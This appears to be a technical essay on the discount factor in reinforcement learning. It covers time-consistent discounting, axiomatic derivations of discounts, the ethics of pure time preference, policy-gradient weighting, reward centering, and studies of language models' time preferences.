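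The hyperbolic agent's advantage depends on knowing how the risk is distributed. Its error rose to 0.814 when it assumed half the true k, and to 0.493 when it assumed twice the true k. When the risk came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, its error was 0.235, only slightly lower than the 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

In Pathworld the agent decides only once. An agent that decides repeatedly should also learn from having survived. If the process has lasted τ days, high rates have become less plausible. Multiplying the original belief by the survival probability e^(−λτ) gives another exponential distribution, with mean k/(1 + kτ). The weight of a reward t days later is then

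1/(1 + kt/(1 + kτ)) = (1 + kτ) / (1 + k(τ + t)).

After the agent has survived τ days, the weight it gives to a date is the weight it gave to that date at the start, multiplied by 1 + kτ. This factor is the same for every date, so the weights meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition and the agent keeps its plans. With k = 1, an agent that has survived ten days gives tomorrow a weight of 11/12. It values the reward of 15 at 13.75 and waits for it, as it planned.

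An agent that restarts the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … each day acts as if it had learned nothing from surviving, which is why it takes the reward of 10.

Hyperbolic weights alone therefore do not prove that an agent is inconsistent. If an experimenter asks on one day about 10 now or 15 tomorrow, and about 10 in ten days or 15 in eleven, both agents choose the 10 in the first case and the 15 in the second. They differ only when day ten arrives, so the experimenter has to offer the second choice again then to tell them apart.

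### Time preferences of language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) had language models choose between $1,000 now and various sums after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the sum that a model would choose as often as the $1,000, then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to these sums. The hyperbolic curve closely matched GPT-4o's choices. As models got larger, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse. These curves do not show whether a model would keep a plan.

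Estimates of how steeply language models discount differ. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the function x/(1 + kd), the present value of a sum x after a delay d, where a larger k means steeper discounting. It used answers in 217 settings, with sums up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and every model discounted more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. The models' k was below 0.005 per day, against about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in 30 days is worth at least $87 now to the models and $72 to people. The two studies used different models and very different delays, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

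*Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and also found the models at the patient end. It used a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting in which an immediate reward has weight 1 and a reward after t periods has weight βδᵗ. A β below 1 produces reversals like the one with 10 and 15. The median β for Gemini was 1.13, which favours the future over the present, and four other models had a δ above 1, which gives a reward more weight the longer it is delayed. Fitting the formula produces values for β and δ even when the answers do not come from a coherent preference.

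Other tests found such incoherence directly. A model with stable preferences should choose the later sum less often as the delay grows and more often as the extra money grows. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline by which the money had to arrive. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the first option could meet it. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters still chose the second about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only the strongest commercial ones chose the first option 95 to 100 per cent of the time, and the smaller Claude models among them relied on a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines. The prompt's wording also matters,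 since asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

Stated choices may also reflect what a model has learned about people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange in which a model chose between up to 20 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks. When the user asked how it had decided, it replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated a discount rate typical of people in such experiments. That explanation may not describe how the model reached its answers. But a model trained on human writing could produce a hyperbolic curve this way without discounting in its own decisions. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) cites a related finding by Yan and colleagues that models value travel time much as people do.

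The usual tests also present every choice at once. The prompt in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) offers $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days as the second of two scenarios, and instructs the model to treat them as completely separate. This can show whether the model's preference depends on how far away the rewards are, but the model never faces the choice on day 30. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing behaviour, because it adapts experiments on children's self-control and tracks a model's waiting minute by minute. Testing time consistency would also require recording the model's plan at the start, keeping its information the same, and checking whether it still follows the plan when the smaller reward becomes available.

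## The discount factor as part of the goal

Time consistency explains why weights that depend only on delay should be exponential, but not why an agent should discount at all, or why γ should be 0.99 instead of 0.9 or 1. A designer who regards γ as part of the goal needs another reason for choosing its value. Some economists and computer scientists derive discounting from axioms about preferences, and some discounts are based on facts about the world, such as interest on money.

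### Koopmans's axioms for streams

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that simple postulates about an endless stream of consumption imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a cleaner version of his axioms for constant discounting. The intuitive ones are:

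- **Sensitivity.** The outcome in the first period sometimes makes a difference.
- **Initial-tradeoff independence.** Whether one pair of outcomes for today and tomorrow is better than another pair does not depend on what comes later.
- **Stationarity.** If two streams begin with the same outcome, dropping it and moving everything else one period earlier does not change which stream is better.

They add that the preferences rank all streams under consideration, that they are continuous, and that the remote future has little effect on any comparison. Preferences meet these conditions exactly when there are a utility function u and a γ between 0 and 1 that rank streams by

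u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …

With independence and stationarity, we can write the value of a stream as the utility of its first outcome plus a value for the rest. By stationarity, this second value must rank streams the same way the original value does. Two additive scales for the same ranking can differ only in their unit and zero point, so the value of the rest is γ times the value it would have if it started today, plus a constant.

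Continuity keeps γ below one. The catching-up criterion, which doesn't discount, satisfies all three intuitive axioms but violates continuity. It ranks a stream that loses 1 today and gains α on every later day above a stream of zeros for every positive α, however small, but below it when α is 0, and continuity doesn't allow this jump. With a discount, the loss is worthwhile only if α is at least (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.01 for γ = 0.99. A designer who thinks any permanent gain justifies a single loss should therefore reject continuity, and can keep the intuitive axioms.

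Other designers would reject stationarity. If a task has a known deadline, two plans may differ only on the last day that counts. Adding a day to the start of both plans pushes the difference past the deadline, where the designer no longer cares about it. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in the model, because people's choices violate it.

Independence can also fail. For example, whether a robot should clean the kitchen today or tomorrow may depend on whether it will clean again the day after tomorrow.

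Under the theorem, γ depends on the designer's preferences. It is 0.99 only for a designer who finds one unit of utility now as good as two units 69 periods later.

### A discount for every state and action

Koopmans's streams involve no chance and no decisions. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from preferences between prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there, and the policy may change over time. There are seven axioms:

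1. Asymmetry: no prospect is both better and worse than another.
2. Negative transitivity: if p is not better than q, and q is not better than r, then p is not better than r.
3. Independence: if p is better than q, it stays better when a lottery replaces both with the same r with the same probability.
4. Continuity: if p is better than q and q better than r, some lottery between p and r is better than q and another is worse.
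5. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two policies that produce the same behaviour from a state are equally good there.
6. Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for the time after an action in the same way before and after taking it.
7. Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps and then switching to another comes as close as one likes to following the first for ever, as n grows.

The first four axioms are a version of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for choice under uncertainty. They hold exactly when preferences rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, which is unique except for its unit and zero point.

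Now fix a state s and an action a, and consider all the plans that begin with a. Their utility today and the expected utility of what follows a rank these plans in the same way, by dynamic consistency. Since both are expected utilities for the same preferences, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. If Γ(s, a) is the multiple and R(s, a) the constant, then

U(s, a then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)].

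This is a Bellman equation in which each state and action has its own discount. Nothing in the axioms makes these discounts equal.

Pitis illustrates this with an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back. The designer assigns a utility of 50 to staying on the high path forever, 0 to the middle path and 100 to the low one. Going down immediately is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle path. Waiting one step first reduces these values to 60 and 70.

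For a step on the high path, the utilities require 60 = R + 70Γ and 50 = R + 50Γ, so Γ is 1/2 and R is 25. For a step on the middle path, they require 70 = R + 80Γ and 0 = R, so Γ is 7/8. No single γ fits both steps, although the utilities satisfy all seven axioms.

Γ can exceed 1. Suppose the agent trips on half of its steps along the high path and slides to the middle one, and Γ is 1.2 for every step along the high path. If the agent tries to stay high and jumps to the low path after a trip, its utility is U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), or 182.5. This is finite because the chance of staying up halves at every step. Earlier derivations by Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein kept the discount at or below 1 by assuming bounded utility for every conceivable sequence of events. Pitis objects that a chess program need not have any preference about a game in which the same pawn makes the same move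 for ever.

The derivation of the equation does not use horizon continuity, the axiom that requires discounting in the long run. An owner who cares only about the long-run average would reject this axiom, because looking after the machine for n weeks and then abandoning it gives an average of 0 for every n, while looking after it forever gives 5/6. Undiscounted tasks that end satisfy all seven axioms.

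The axioms also require comparing prospects that start in different states, although an agent never has to choose between such prospects. Pitis concedes that these preferences are hard to express in practice and imagines a designer who chooses without knowing where the agent will start.

### The same best policy for any discount

A fixed γ can still reproduce the best policy. For any γ below 1, Pitis sets the reward to

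R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ E[U*(s′)],

where U*(s, a) is the utility of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. Adding γE[U*(s′)] to this reward gives back U*(s, a), so the optimal utilities solve the ordinary Bellman equation. The resulting process has the same optimal policy and the same optimal values as the true preferences, and only one reward function achieves this for each γ.

Other policies get the wrong values. With γ = 0.9, a step on the high path has a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, and one on the middle path has a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. These rewards are correct for an agent that waits one step and then goes down. If it waits longer, the error grows:

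| Steps before going down | High path: true utility | High path: value at γ = 0.9 | Middle path: true utility | Middle path: value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 55 | 51 | 61.25 | 61 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 42.9 | 53.6 | 52.9 |
| Never goes down | 50 | −30 | 0 | −20 |

In the last row, the middle path beats the high path by exactly 10 for every γ, which reverses the designer's ranking. An agent that has not yet discovered the jump to the low path would therefore leave the high path for the middle one and stay there.

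Pitis also proves that in finite processes an agent's true loss is a linear function of its loss in the fixed-γ process. Reducing the fixed-γ loss therefore tends to reduce the true loss, but the reversal on the cliff remains possible.

Whether γ is part of the goal thus depends on what the designer wants. If the designer only wants the right policy to be optimal, any γ will do, because the reward can be chosen to make it so. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) notes that a reward of +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other makes any policy that prescribes one action in each state optimal. This works even at γ = 0. But γ matters if the designer also cares how imperfect policies rank, and most agents learn imperfect policies in practice.

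### Which preferences have this form

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add only one axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. This axiom, memorylessness, means that past events do not affect the comparison of two future lotteries. Together, the axioms give each transition a reward and a positive multiplier for everything after it. Making every multiplier equal to 1 requires a stronger axiom, additivity, which implies that one can optimize each unknown part of a sequence without regard to the others. Under additivity, a discount can enter only as a chance that the process ends.

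*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses preferences over finite histories. Its additional axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that putting the same transition t in front of two histories A and B multiply the gap between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. The axiom expresses this gap through lotteries. If γ(t) = 1/2, a two-thirds chance of t followed by A and a one-third chance of B must be exactly as good as a two-thirds chance of t followed by B and a one-third chance of A. Preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if they can be represented by a reward and a discount for each transition. The preferences determine the discount, so the designer cannot choose it separately.

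*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats rewards as the syntax of a goal and an ordering of behaviour as its meaning. A reward of 7 has no meaning until one knows the rule for combining rewards, and the discount is part of that rule.

Some reasonable goals violate the axioms. Suppose a machine's owner wants the highest income among plans with an accident risk of at most 1 per cent. Plan A earns 1 with no risk, and plan B earns 2 with a risk of 2 per cent, so the owner chooses A. If a fair coin decides whether the plan goes ahead or the machine stands idle, B's risk falls to 1 per cent and it earns 1 on average, against 0.5 for A. The owner now chooses B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example of this kind. They also consider an agent that dislikes variance, which may prefer a reward of 0 next if luck has already given it 1, and a reward of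 1 if luck has given it 0. This violates their fifth axiom, but adding the past reward to the state removes the violation.

Later work relaxes some of the axioms. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the independence axiom only to chance in the environment, not to an agent's own random choices, and still derives a discount that depends on state and action. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows the same plan to have a different utility after a traumatic history than after an elating one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) covers lexicographic goals, in which a second reward matters only when the first is tied. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that if a single reward can express every goal, no goals can be incomparable.

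A goal may also combine several discounts. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that can work or play at each step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. If the agent adds the two discounted totals, working forever is worth 3, and playing once and then working forever is worth 3.2, so it plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it makes the same calculation, so it plays forever and gets a total of 1.

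Pitis proves that a reward and discount that depend only on the state and action cannot combine such objectives consistently unless the objectives have equal discounts. The agent can solve this by remembering how far each objective has already been discounted, which takes one additional number per objective. After one step of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again before working is then worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, and working at once is worth 2.7, so the agent works. A robot that serves two people with different patience therefore needs this memory as well as a discount.

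### Interest and tasks that stop

A designer can also justify a discount without preferring earlier rewards. If rewards are money and the owner can lend and borrow at an interest rate i per step, a payment of 1 in the next step is worth 1/(1 + i) now, so γ = 1/(1 + i). This argument fails for rewards that nobody can lend, such as points in a game. It also gives a much higher γ than designers usually choose. At 5 per cent interest a year, γ for the weekly machine is 0.9991, while a γ of 0.99 would imply 69 per cent a year.

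The chance that the process ends at each step can also justify a discount, but γ = 0.99 then implies an average lifetime of only 100 steps. For a robot that acts ten times a second, this justification would require it to break down after ten seconds on average.

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) gives each transition its own discount and sets it to 0 where a task ends. Suppose an agent walks through three states, receives a reward of −1 per step, and goes back to the first state when it leaves the last. If the discount is 0 on the restart and 1 on every other transition, the agent's return includes only rewards from the current walk. This turns an episodic task into a continuing one without an artificial terminal state.

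White's discount of zero at the end of a task is clearly justified, because nothing after the end belongs to the task. The discount in her taxi example has a different justification. The taxi receives a penalty of 1 per step plus a small penalty for each turn, and the turn penalty doubles with a passenger on board. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi learned to ignore the turns that would follow, and the total penalty for a trip was 8. With 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it approached the passenger from a better direction, and the total fell to 7.7. The 0.1 is there because it produces a better route, not because the trip might end at the pickup.

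### What 0.99 per step means in seconds

The effect of a per-step discount over time depends on how long each step lasts. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.99 halves a reward's weight in about seven seconds and reduces it to 0.0024 after a minute.

| Length of a step | Time in which γ = 0.99 halves a weight | γ for interest of 5 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 6.9 seconds | 1 − 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
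| 1 minute | 69 minutes | 1 − 9.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 day | 69 days | 0.99987 |
| 1 year | 69 years | 0.952 |

If an engineer makes the same robot act a hundred times a second instead of ten, γ must rise from 0.99 to its tenth root, 0.999, to keep the same preference. Leaving γ at 0.99 would make the robot discount future rewards ten times as fast. Pitis compares this with interest rates, which are larger per year than per month. Small changes in γ also matter. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 100 at γ = 0.990 and 111 at γ = 0.991.

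A designer can use these figures to check whether a discount factor matches the goal. If the designer wants a robot to have a room tidy after ten minutes, a discount factor of 0.99 does not express that goal, because it gives the tidy room a weight of 0.99⁶⁰⁰⁰, about 10⁻²⁶. None of the derivations from preferences justifies using 0.99 here, since they all take the discount factor from what the designer prefers.

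### Should later welfare count for less?

Interest and the risk of ending are reasons to discount, but they differ from pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial point of view, when people live does not affect the value of their happiness, except insofar as the future is uncertain. Ramsey's refusal to discount later generations rests on the same idea. The argument's premises are that everyone's welfare counts equally and that a date alone is not a relevant difference between people.

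With γ = 0.99 per year, the welfare of one person today counts for more than that of 152 people living 500 years from now. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal showed in 1974 that, in a model economy that depends on an exhaustible resource, any positive discount rate undermines the well-being of generations in the far future, even when well-being could be kept from ever falling.

The objection applies where rewards stand for people's welfare, but not where they are points in a video game. Sidgwick extended the idea to a single life, and thought a later good should count as much as an equal and equally certain earlier one.

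One reply is that a planner who weights all dates equally may have no best plan. In a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a participant sums up Koopmans's finding that, when time has no end, some discount rates leave no utility function to maximize. A paper in the same volume describes a case in which a planner gives weight to population size and postponing the benefit of an initial sacrifice always increases utility, so nobody would ever enjoy the benefit. But only some problems with an endless future have this difficulty. In a decision process with finitely many states and actions, average overtaking treats all dates alike and still has an optimal policy.

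Equal weights also require large sacrifices from the earliest generations, since any permanent gain then justifies any one-time loss. A defender of discounting can reply that people may favour themselves to some degree, as parents may favour their own children. This justifies giving the present generation more weight than all later ones, but not giving the tenth more weight than the eleventh, as a constant γ does. Weights that favour only the present also lead later generations to reverse earlier plans, because each generation in turn becomes the present one.

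Consistency has a drawback here too, because if plans never change, the first period's preferences determine all later choices (Pitis, 2023). Giving every generation a positive weight barely helps. If utilities are bounded, some finite number of early generations still determines the choice.

The agent that chooses between work and play illustrates the conflict. Playing once and then working forever gives it a value of 3.2 instead of 3 at the first step, without lowering its value at any later step. But the same reasoning applies at every later step, and if the agent always follows it, its value at each step is 1. Pitis proposes a compromise, "historical discounting", in which the influence of earlier decision-makers fades by a factor η per step. In one calculation, the agent's preferences shift over ten steps towards occasional play. With η = 0.98, it plays once, works for 50 steps and then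 plays every tenth step. Its value at the first step is 3.198, close to the maximum of 3.2.

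## The discount factor as a setting of the learning algorithm

Most programmers tune γ like the step size rather than derive it from axioms. They try several values and keep the one with which the agent collects the most reward. Naik and colleagues, who also supplied the two-choice example, argue that in tasks that never end, γ can only be a setting of the algorithm, because discounted values no longer define a best policy once the program is too small to represent the optimal one.

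### Policies that discounted values cannot rank

Under discounting, one policy is at least as good as another if its value is at least as high in every state. If each of two policies has the higher value in some state, neither is better. This isn't a problem when the program stores a table, because at least one policy is best from every state, but a neural network, or any formula with few adjustable numbers, may be unable to represent that policy.

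Suppose the owner's program has a single adjustable number, the probability of running the machine, which applies to good and worn machines alike. With γ = 0.9, two settings compare as follows:

| Probability of running | Value of good | Value of worn | Share of weeks worn | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.64 | 5.70 | 0.44 | 0.622 |
| 0.9 | 6.93 | 5.65 | 0.64 | 0.611 |

Each setting is better starting from one state and worse starting from the other. A good machine's value is highest at a probability of about 0.93 and a worn one's at about 0.84, so no setting is best from both.

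Ranking all policies requires combining the values of the states into a single number. Naik and colleagues weight each state's value by the share of time the policy spends in that state. The result is the policy's average reward divided by 1 − γ. In the table, 0.56 × 6.64 + 0.44 × 5.70 is 6.22, ten times the average reward of 0.622. Changing γ changes the multiplier but not the ranking. The ranking is also the same for any other weights on delays, provided their sum is finite, because an agent that starts in its long-run mix of states expects the average reward at every later step. This excludes hyperbolic weights, whose sum is infinite.

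Q-learning can fail to maximize the average reward at some values of γ, because it chooses the action with the highest discounted value in each state and ignores how that choice changes the mix of states. In the two-choice example, it goes left when γ is too low. The discount factor drops out only for an algorithm that maximizes the weighted average itself.

### If the start matters

The argument depends on the choice of weights. If the weights are fixed in advance, discounted values rank all policies and γ affects the ranking. For example, *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines the objective in the usual way, as the expected discounted return from a fixed distribution of starting states. With this objective, running with probability 0.9 in the table is better than 0.8 if the machine has more than about a 14 per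 cent chance of being good at the start, and worse if the chance is lower.

Naik and colleagues object that this gives undue weight to the beginning of an agent's life, when the agent may never see the starting states again. The objection is a judgement about which states matter, so how strong it is depends on the task. If a controller cools a data centre for years, makes ten decisions a minute and is weighted by the start with γ = 0.99, its score depends mainly on its first ten minutes. But the start does matter to a firm that rents a new machine to each customer, and it also matters when discounting represents a constant chance that the process ends.

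*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* gives a similar answer for any other fixed weighting of states. As γ approaches one, the weights stop mattering. At a fixed γ, a designer has to tell the agent how much each state counts, which the paper treats as an extension of the usual problem that may be useful in some applications. The title's claim is therefore true when optimality is defined state by state, but discounting does define an optimization problem once a designer supplies the weights.

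### Training with a discount and scoring without one

Researchers usually report undiscounted reward, even when they train with a discount. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, trained simulated robots with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method with a policy (the actor) and learned values (the critic). They set the critic's γ to 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1 and scored each run by its undiscounted total reward per episode. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so the critic's values were well defined at γ = 1, the setting that matched the score. They tuned the learning rate for every setting and averaged 30 runs. The best γ was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually lowered performance.

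Part of the explanation is variance. PPO trains the critic on the sum of the later rewards in the episode. If each of 1,000 rewards had independent noise with a variance of 1, the sum would have a variance of 1,000 without a discount and about 50 with γ = 0.99.

Zhang and colleagues found that variance was only part of the explanation. They trained the critic on one step at a time and averaged over extra sampled transitions to reduce the noise. With γ = 1, the extra transitions made performance significantly worse in four of six tasks, which suggests that the critic generalized poorly to states outside its training data. They then replaced the discount with a fixed horizon of H steps. When the network learned values only for horizons up to H, the best H was usually below 1,024. When it learned all 1,024 horizons regardless of H, H = 1,024 was almost always among the best. They conclude that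 values over different horizons require different internal features, and that the features for long horizons may be harder to learn.

### The missing weight on later steps

If the goal is the discounted return from the start, the policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters:

E[ Σ γᵗ ψ(sₜ, aₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Here ψ is the change in parameters that makes the action more likely, and Q is the discounted value of the action. The discount appears inside Q and again in the factor γᵗ, which gives less weight to later steps. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular code library. All eight omit the factor γᵗ, and only one of the corresponding papers mentions this.

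Keeping the factor gives the 500th step of an episode a weight of 0.007 when γ = 0.99, so the program learns almost nothing from most of its data.

But without the factor, the update may not be the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas prove this with an agent that earns 1 if it chooses to continue twice in a row. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of continuing in the first and second states, each with its own parameter, and let p₁′ and p₂′ be their derivatives. The update is γp₁′p₂ for the first parameter and p₁p₂′ for the second. If these were the partial derivatives of one function, differentiating the first with respect to the second parameter would give the same result as differentiating the second with respect to the first parameter. The results are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which are equal only when γ = 1.

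In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, the update leads to the policy with the lowest return, whether or not rewards are discounted. One parameter sets the probability of action 1 in every state. The first choice pays +1 for action 1 and −1 for action 2. The second pays −2 for action 1 and +2 for action 2, followed by a later reward of +100 for action 1 or −100 for action 2. With γ = 0, the correct gradient counts only the first choice and moves towards action 1. Without the factor γᵗ, the update also counts the second choice. Because Q ignores the later reward, the second choice's contribution favours action 2 and is twice as large as the first's. The agent ends up always taking action 2 and collects −99 in total. Nota and Thomas write that long tasks can produce the same failure at γ = 0.99 or higher.

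This failure occurs only when states share parameters. In a table with a separate entry for each state and action, omitting γᵗ affects how fast each state's action probabilities change but not their direction. Wang and colleagues prove that exact updates without γᵗ still converge to the optimal return in this case, assuming that the agent can start in any state and that either every policy eventually terminates or every policy keeps visiting all states without a fixed cycle.

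For policies with shared parameters, the error in the update's direction shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the same update as an approximation to the undiscounted gradient. For this kind of method, *Theoretical Guarantees of Fictitious Discount Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an error bound that stays above zero for any fixed episode length, however long training lasts.

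Zhang and colleagues put the factor back into PPO and tested it on 12 tasks, each pairing a simulated robot with a value of γ. In eight of them, PPO did better without the factor, even when they measured performance by the discounted return. They attribute this to late steps helping the network learn useful features. Giving the late steps a separate policy that shared the network's lower layers recovered all of the advantage in about five of the eight tasks.

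They also reversed the sign of the reward once γᵗ had fallen below 0.05, which takes 59 steps at γ = 0.95. The late steps then hardly affected the discounted score, but they pushed the policy towards the opposite behaviour. PPO with the factor now did much better than PPO without it in 10 of 12 tasks.

### Why a lower discount factor can help

Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, found that planning with a γ below the true one can give better policies when the values are only approximate. The standard bound on the greedy policy's loss partly explains this. If the values are off by at most ε, the bound falls from 198ε at γ = 0.99 to 18ε at γ = 0.9. They show that such bounds are too loose to explain the whole improvement, and derive tighter ones for problems with sporadic rewards, such as Tetris.

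Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, study agents that estimate transition probabilities from data. They argue that a shorter horizon protects against overfitting because it restricts the policies that planning can produce.

For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two jobs. Job A pays 0.5 and job B pays nothing. After either job, the next ten steps are equally likely to pay 0.1 each or nothing, and then the agent chooses again. Job A is better, but the agent has to estimate the odds from one trial of each job. There is a 25 per cent chance that paid steps follow B's trial but not A's. With γ = 0.99, the paid steps are worth 0.95 at the time of the choice, so the agent then wrongly picks B. With γ = 0.8 they are worth 0.36, which is less than the 0.5 from job A, so it always picks A. Five trials of each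 job reduce the error rate at γ = 0.99 to 5.5 per cent. But if paid steps really did always follow B and never A, B would be the better job, and an agent planning with γ = 0.8 would still pick A however much data it had.

*HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a planner that uses a learned model, with the horizon counted in steps. The planner predicts the results of short sequences of actions, acts, and plans again at every step. The experiment changed only the planning horizon of networks that had already trained for 100,000 steps. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps in all four tasks. At 20 steps, scores on three of the tasks were 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at the usual setting of 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. Prediction errors accumulate as the planner looks further ahead.

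Besides giving less weight to distant rewards, a lower discount factor has the same effect on the best policy as assuming that actions sometimes send the agent to a random state. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this by mixing the estimated transition probabilities with a uniform distribution over all states, which gets weight ε. The uniform part adds the same amount to the score of every action in every state, so it does not affect the best policy. The best policy is therefore the same as in the original problem with discount factor (1 − ε)γ. If the true γ is 0.99, planning with 0.9 gives the same policy as assuming that every action has a 1-in-11 chance of sending the agent to a random state. *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to any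 distribution that is the same for all states and actions.

The assumption fits poorly when some actions have much more data than others. The 1-in-11 weight is equivalent to adding one invented observation for every ten real ones. An action with ten observations gets one, and an action with a thousand gets a hundred, although it needs the correction least. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) shows that this leads to poor performance on uneven data and proposes setting the strength of the correction separately for each state and action.

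Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show a similar equivalence for several methods that learn values without a model, where lowering γ is the same as adding a penalty to the training loss. In their experiments, the benefit of lowering γ depended strongly on the amount of data, its distribution, and how quickly the process forgets its starting state.

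### Subtracting the average reward

Some of the trouble with a γ near one comes from the constant g/(1 − γ) in every discounted value. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) removes it by subtracting an estimate R̄ of the average reward from every reward. The simplest estimate is a running average of the observed rewards. Q-learning with reward centering instead updates R̄ with the temporal-difference error, as differential Q-learning does and for the same reason. The only difference between the two methods is that Q-learning with reward centering multiplies the value of the next state by γ, so they are identical at γ = 1.

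They tested the method on continuing tasks and scored the average reward per step. In the first task, jobs with four priorities arrive at a set of servers, and the agent accepts or rejects each job. Accepting one pays 1, 2, 4 or 8 according to its priority. The authors compared the size of the learned values in states that the agent visited late in training:

| Discount factor | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
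|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 4.78 | 12.95 | 26.57 | 267.91 | 1,434.47 |
| Centered Q-learning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Without centering, performance got worse at large γ for a broad range of step sizes. With centering, it kept improving up to γ = 1 for a wide range of η, the constant that scales the updates of R̄. The same pattern appeared when the agent had to move a puck to changing targets and when it had to balance a pendulum, using a neural network to store the values. In a game of catching falling fruit, Q-learning with a simpler formula did well at large γ even without centering.

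Centering also helped when a constant was added to every reward. In a continuing task, this does not change which policy is best, but it changes every discounted value by the constant divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, adding 8 raises every value by 800. The server task was run with −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 added to every reward. Standard Q-learning behaved very differently across these five versions, while centered Q-learning learned about equally fast in all of them. In the fruit game, subtracting 2 from every reward made the uncentered results vary strongly with γ.

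The convergence proof covers only the tabular case, and R̄ can converge to a value other than the exact average reward. In preliminary runs with PPO on six simulated robots, ten runs each, performance improved slightly on all six, most clearly on the humanoid.

Reward centering does not carry over to tasks that end. If an agent in a maze receives −1 per step until it reaches the exit, the average reward is −1. Subtracting it makes every reward 0, so wandering becomes as good as leaving. "Reward Centering" suggests using the method to change γ during learning, starting low while the agent knows little and raising it later. When γ changes, the algorithm can recompute the large constant at once from R̄ and has to relearn only the small remainder.

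### Language models and capped episodes

In reinforcement learning for language models, an action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the state is the text so far. Often the only reward is a score for the finished answer. Discounting can then make that reward count for almost nothing at the start of a long answer. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 10,000-token answer has a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁴ at the first token.

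Some common methods have no γ. One is group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, released in 2025. This method samples several answers to the same question, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and applies the result equally to every token of the answer, as a method with γ = 1 would.

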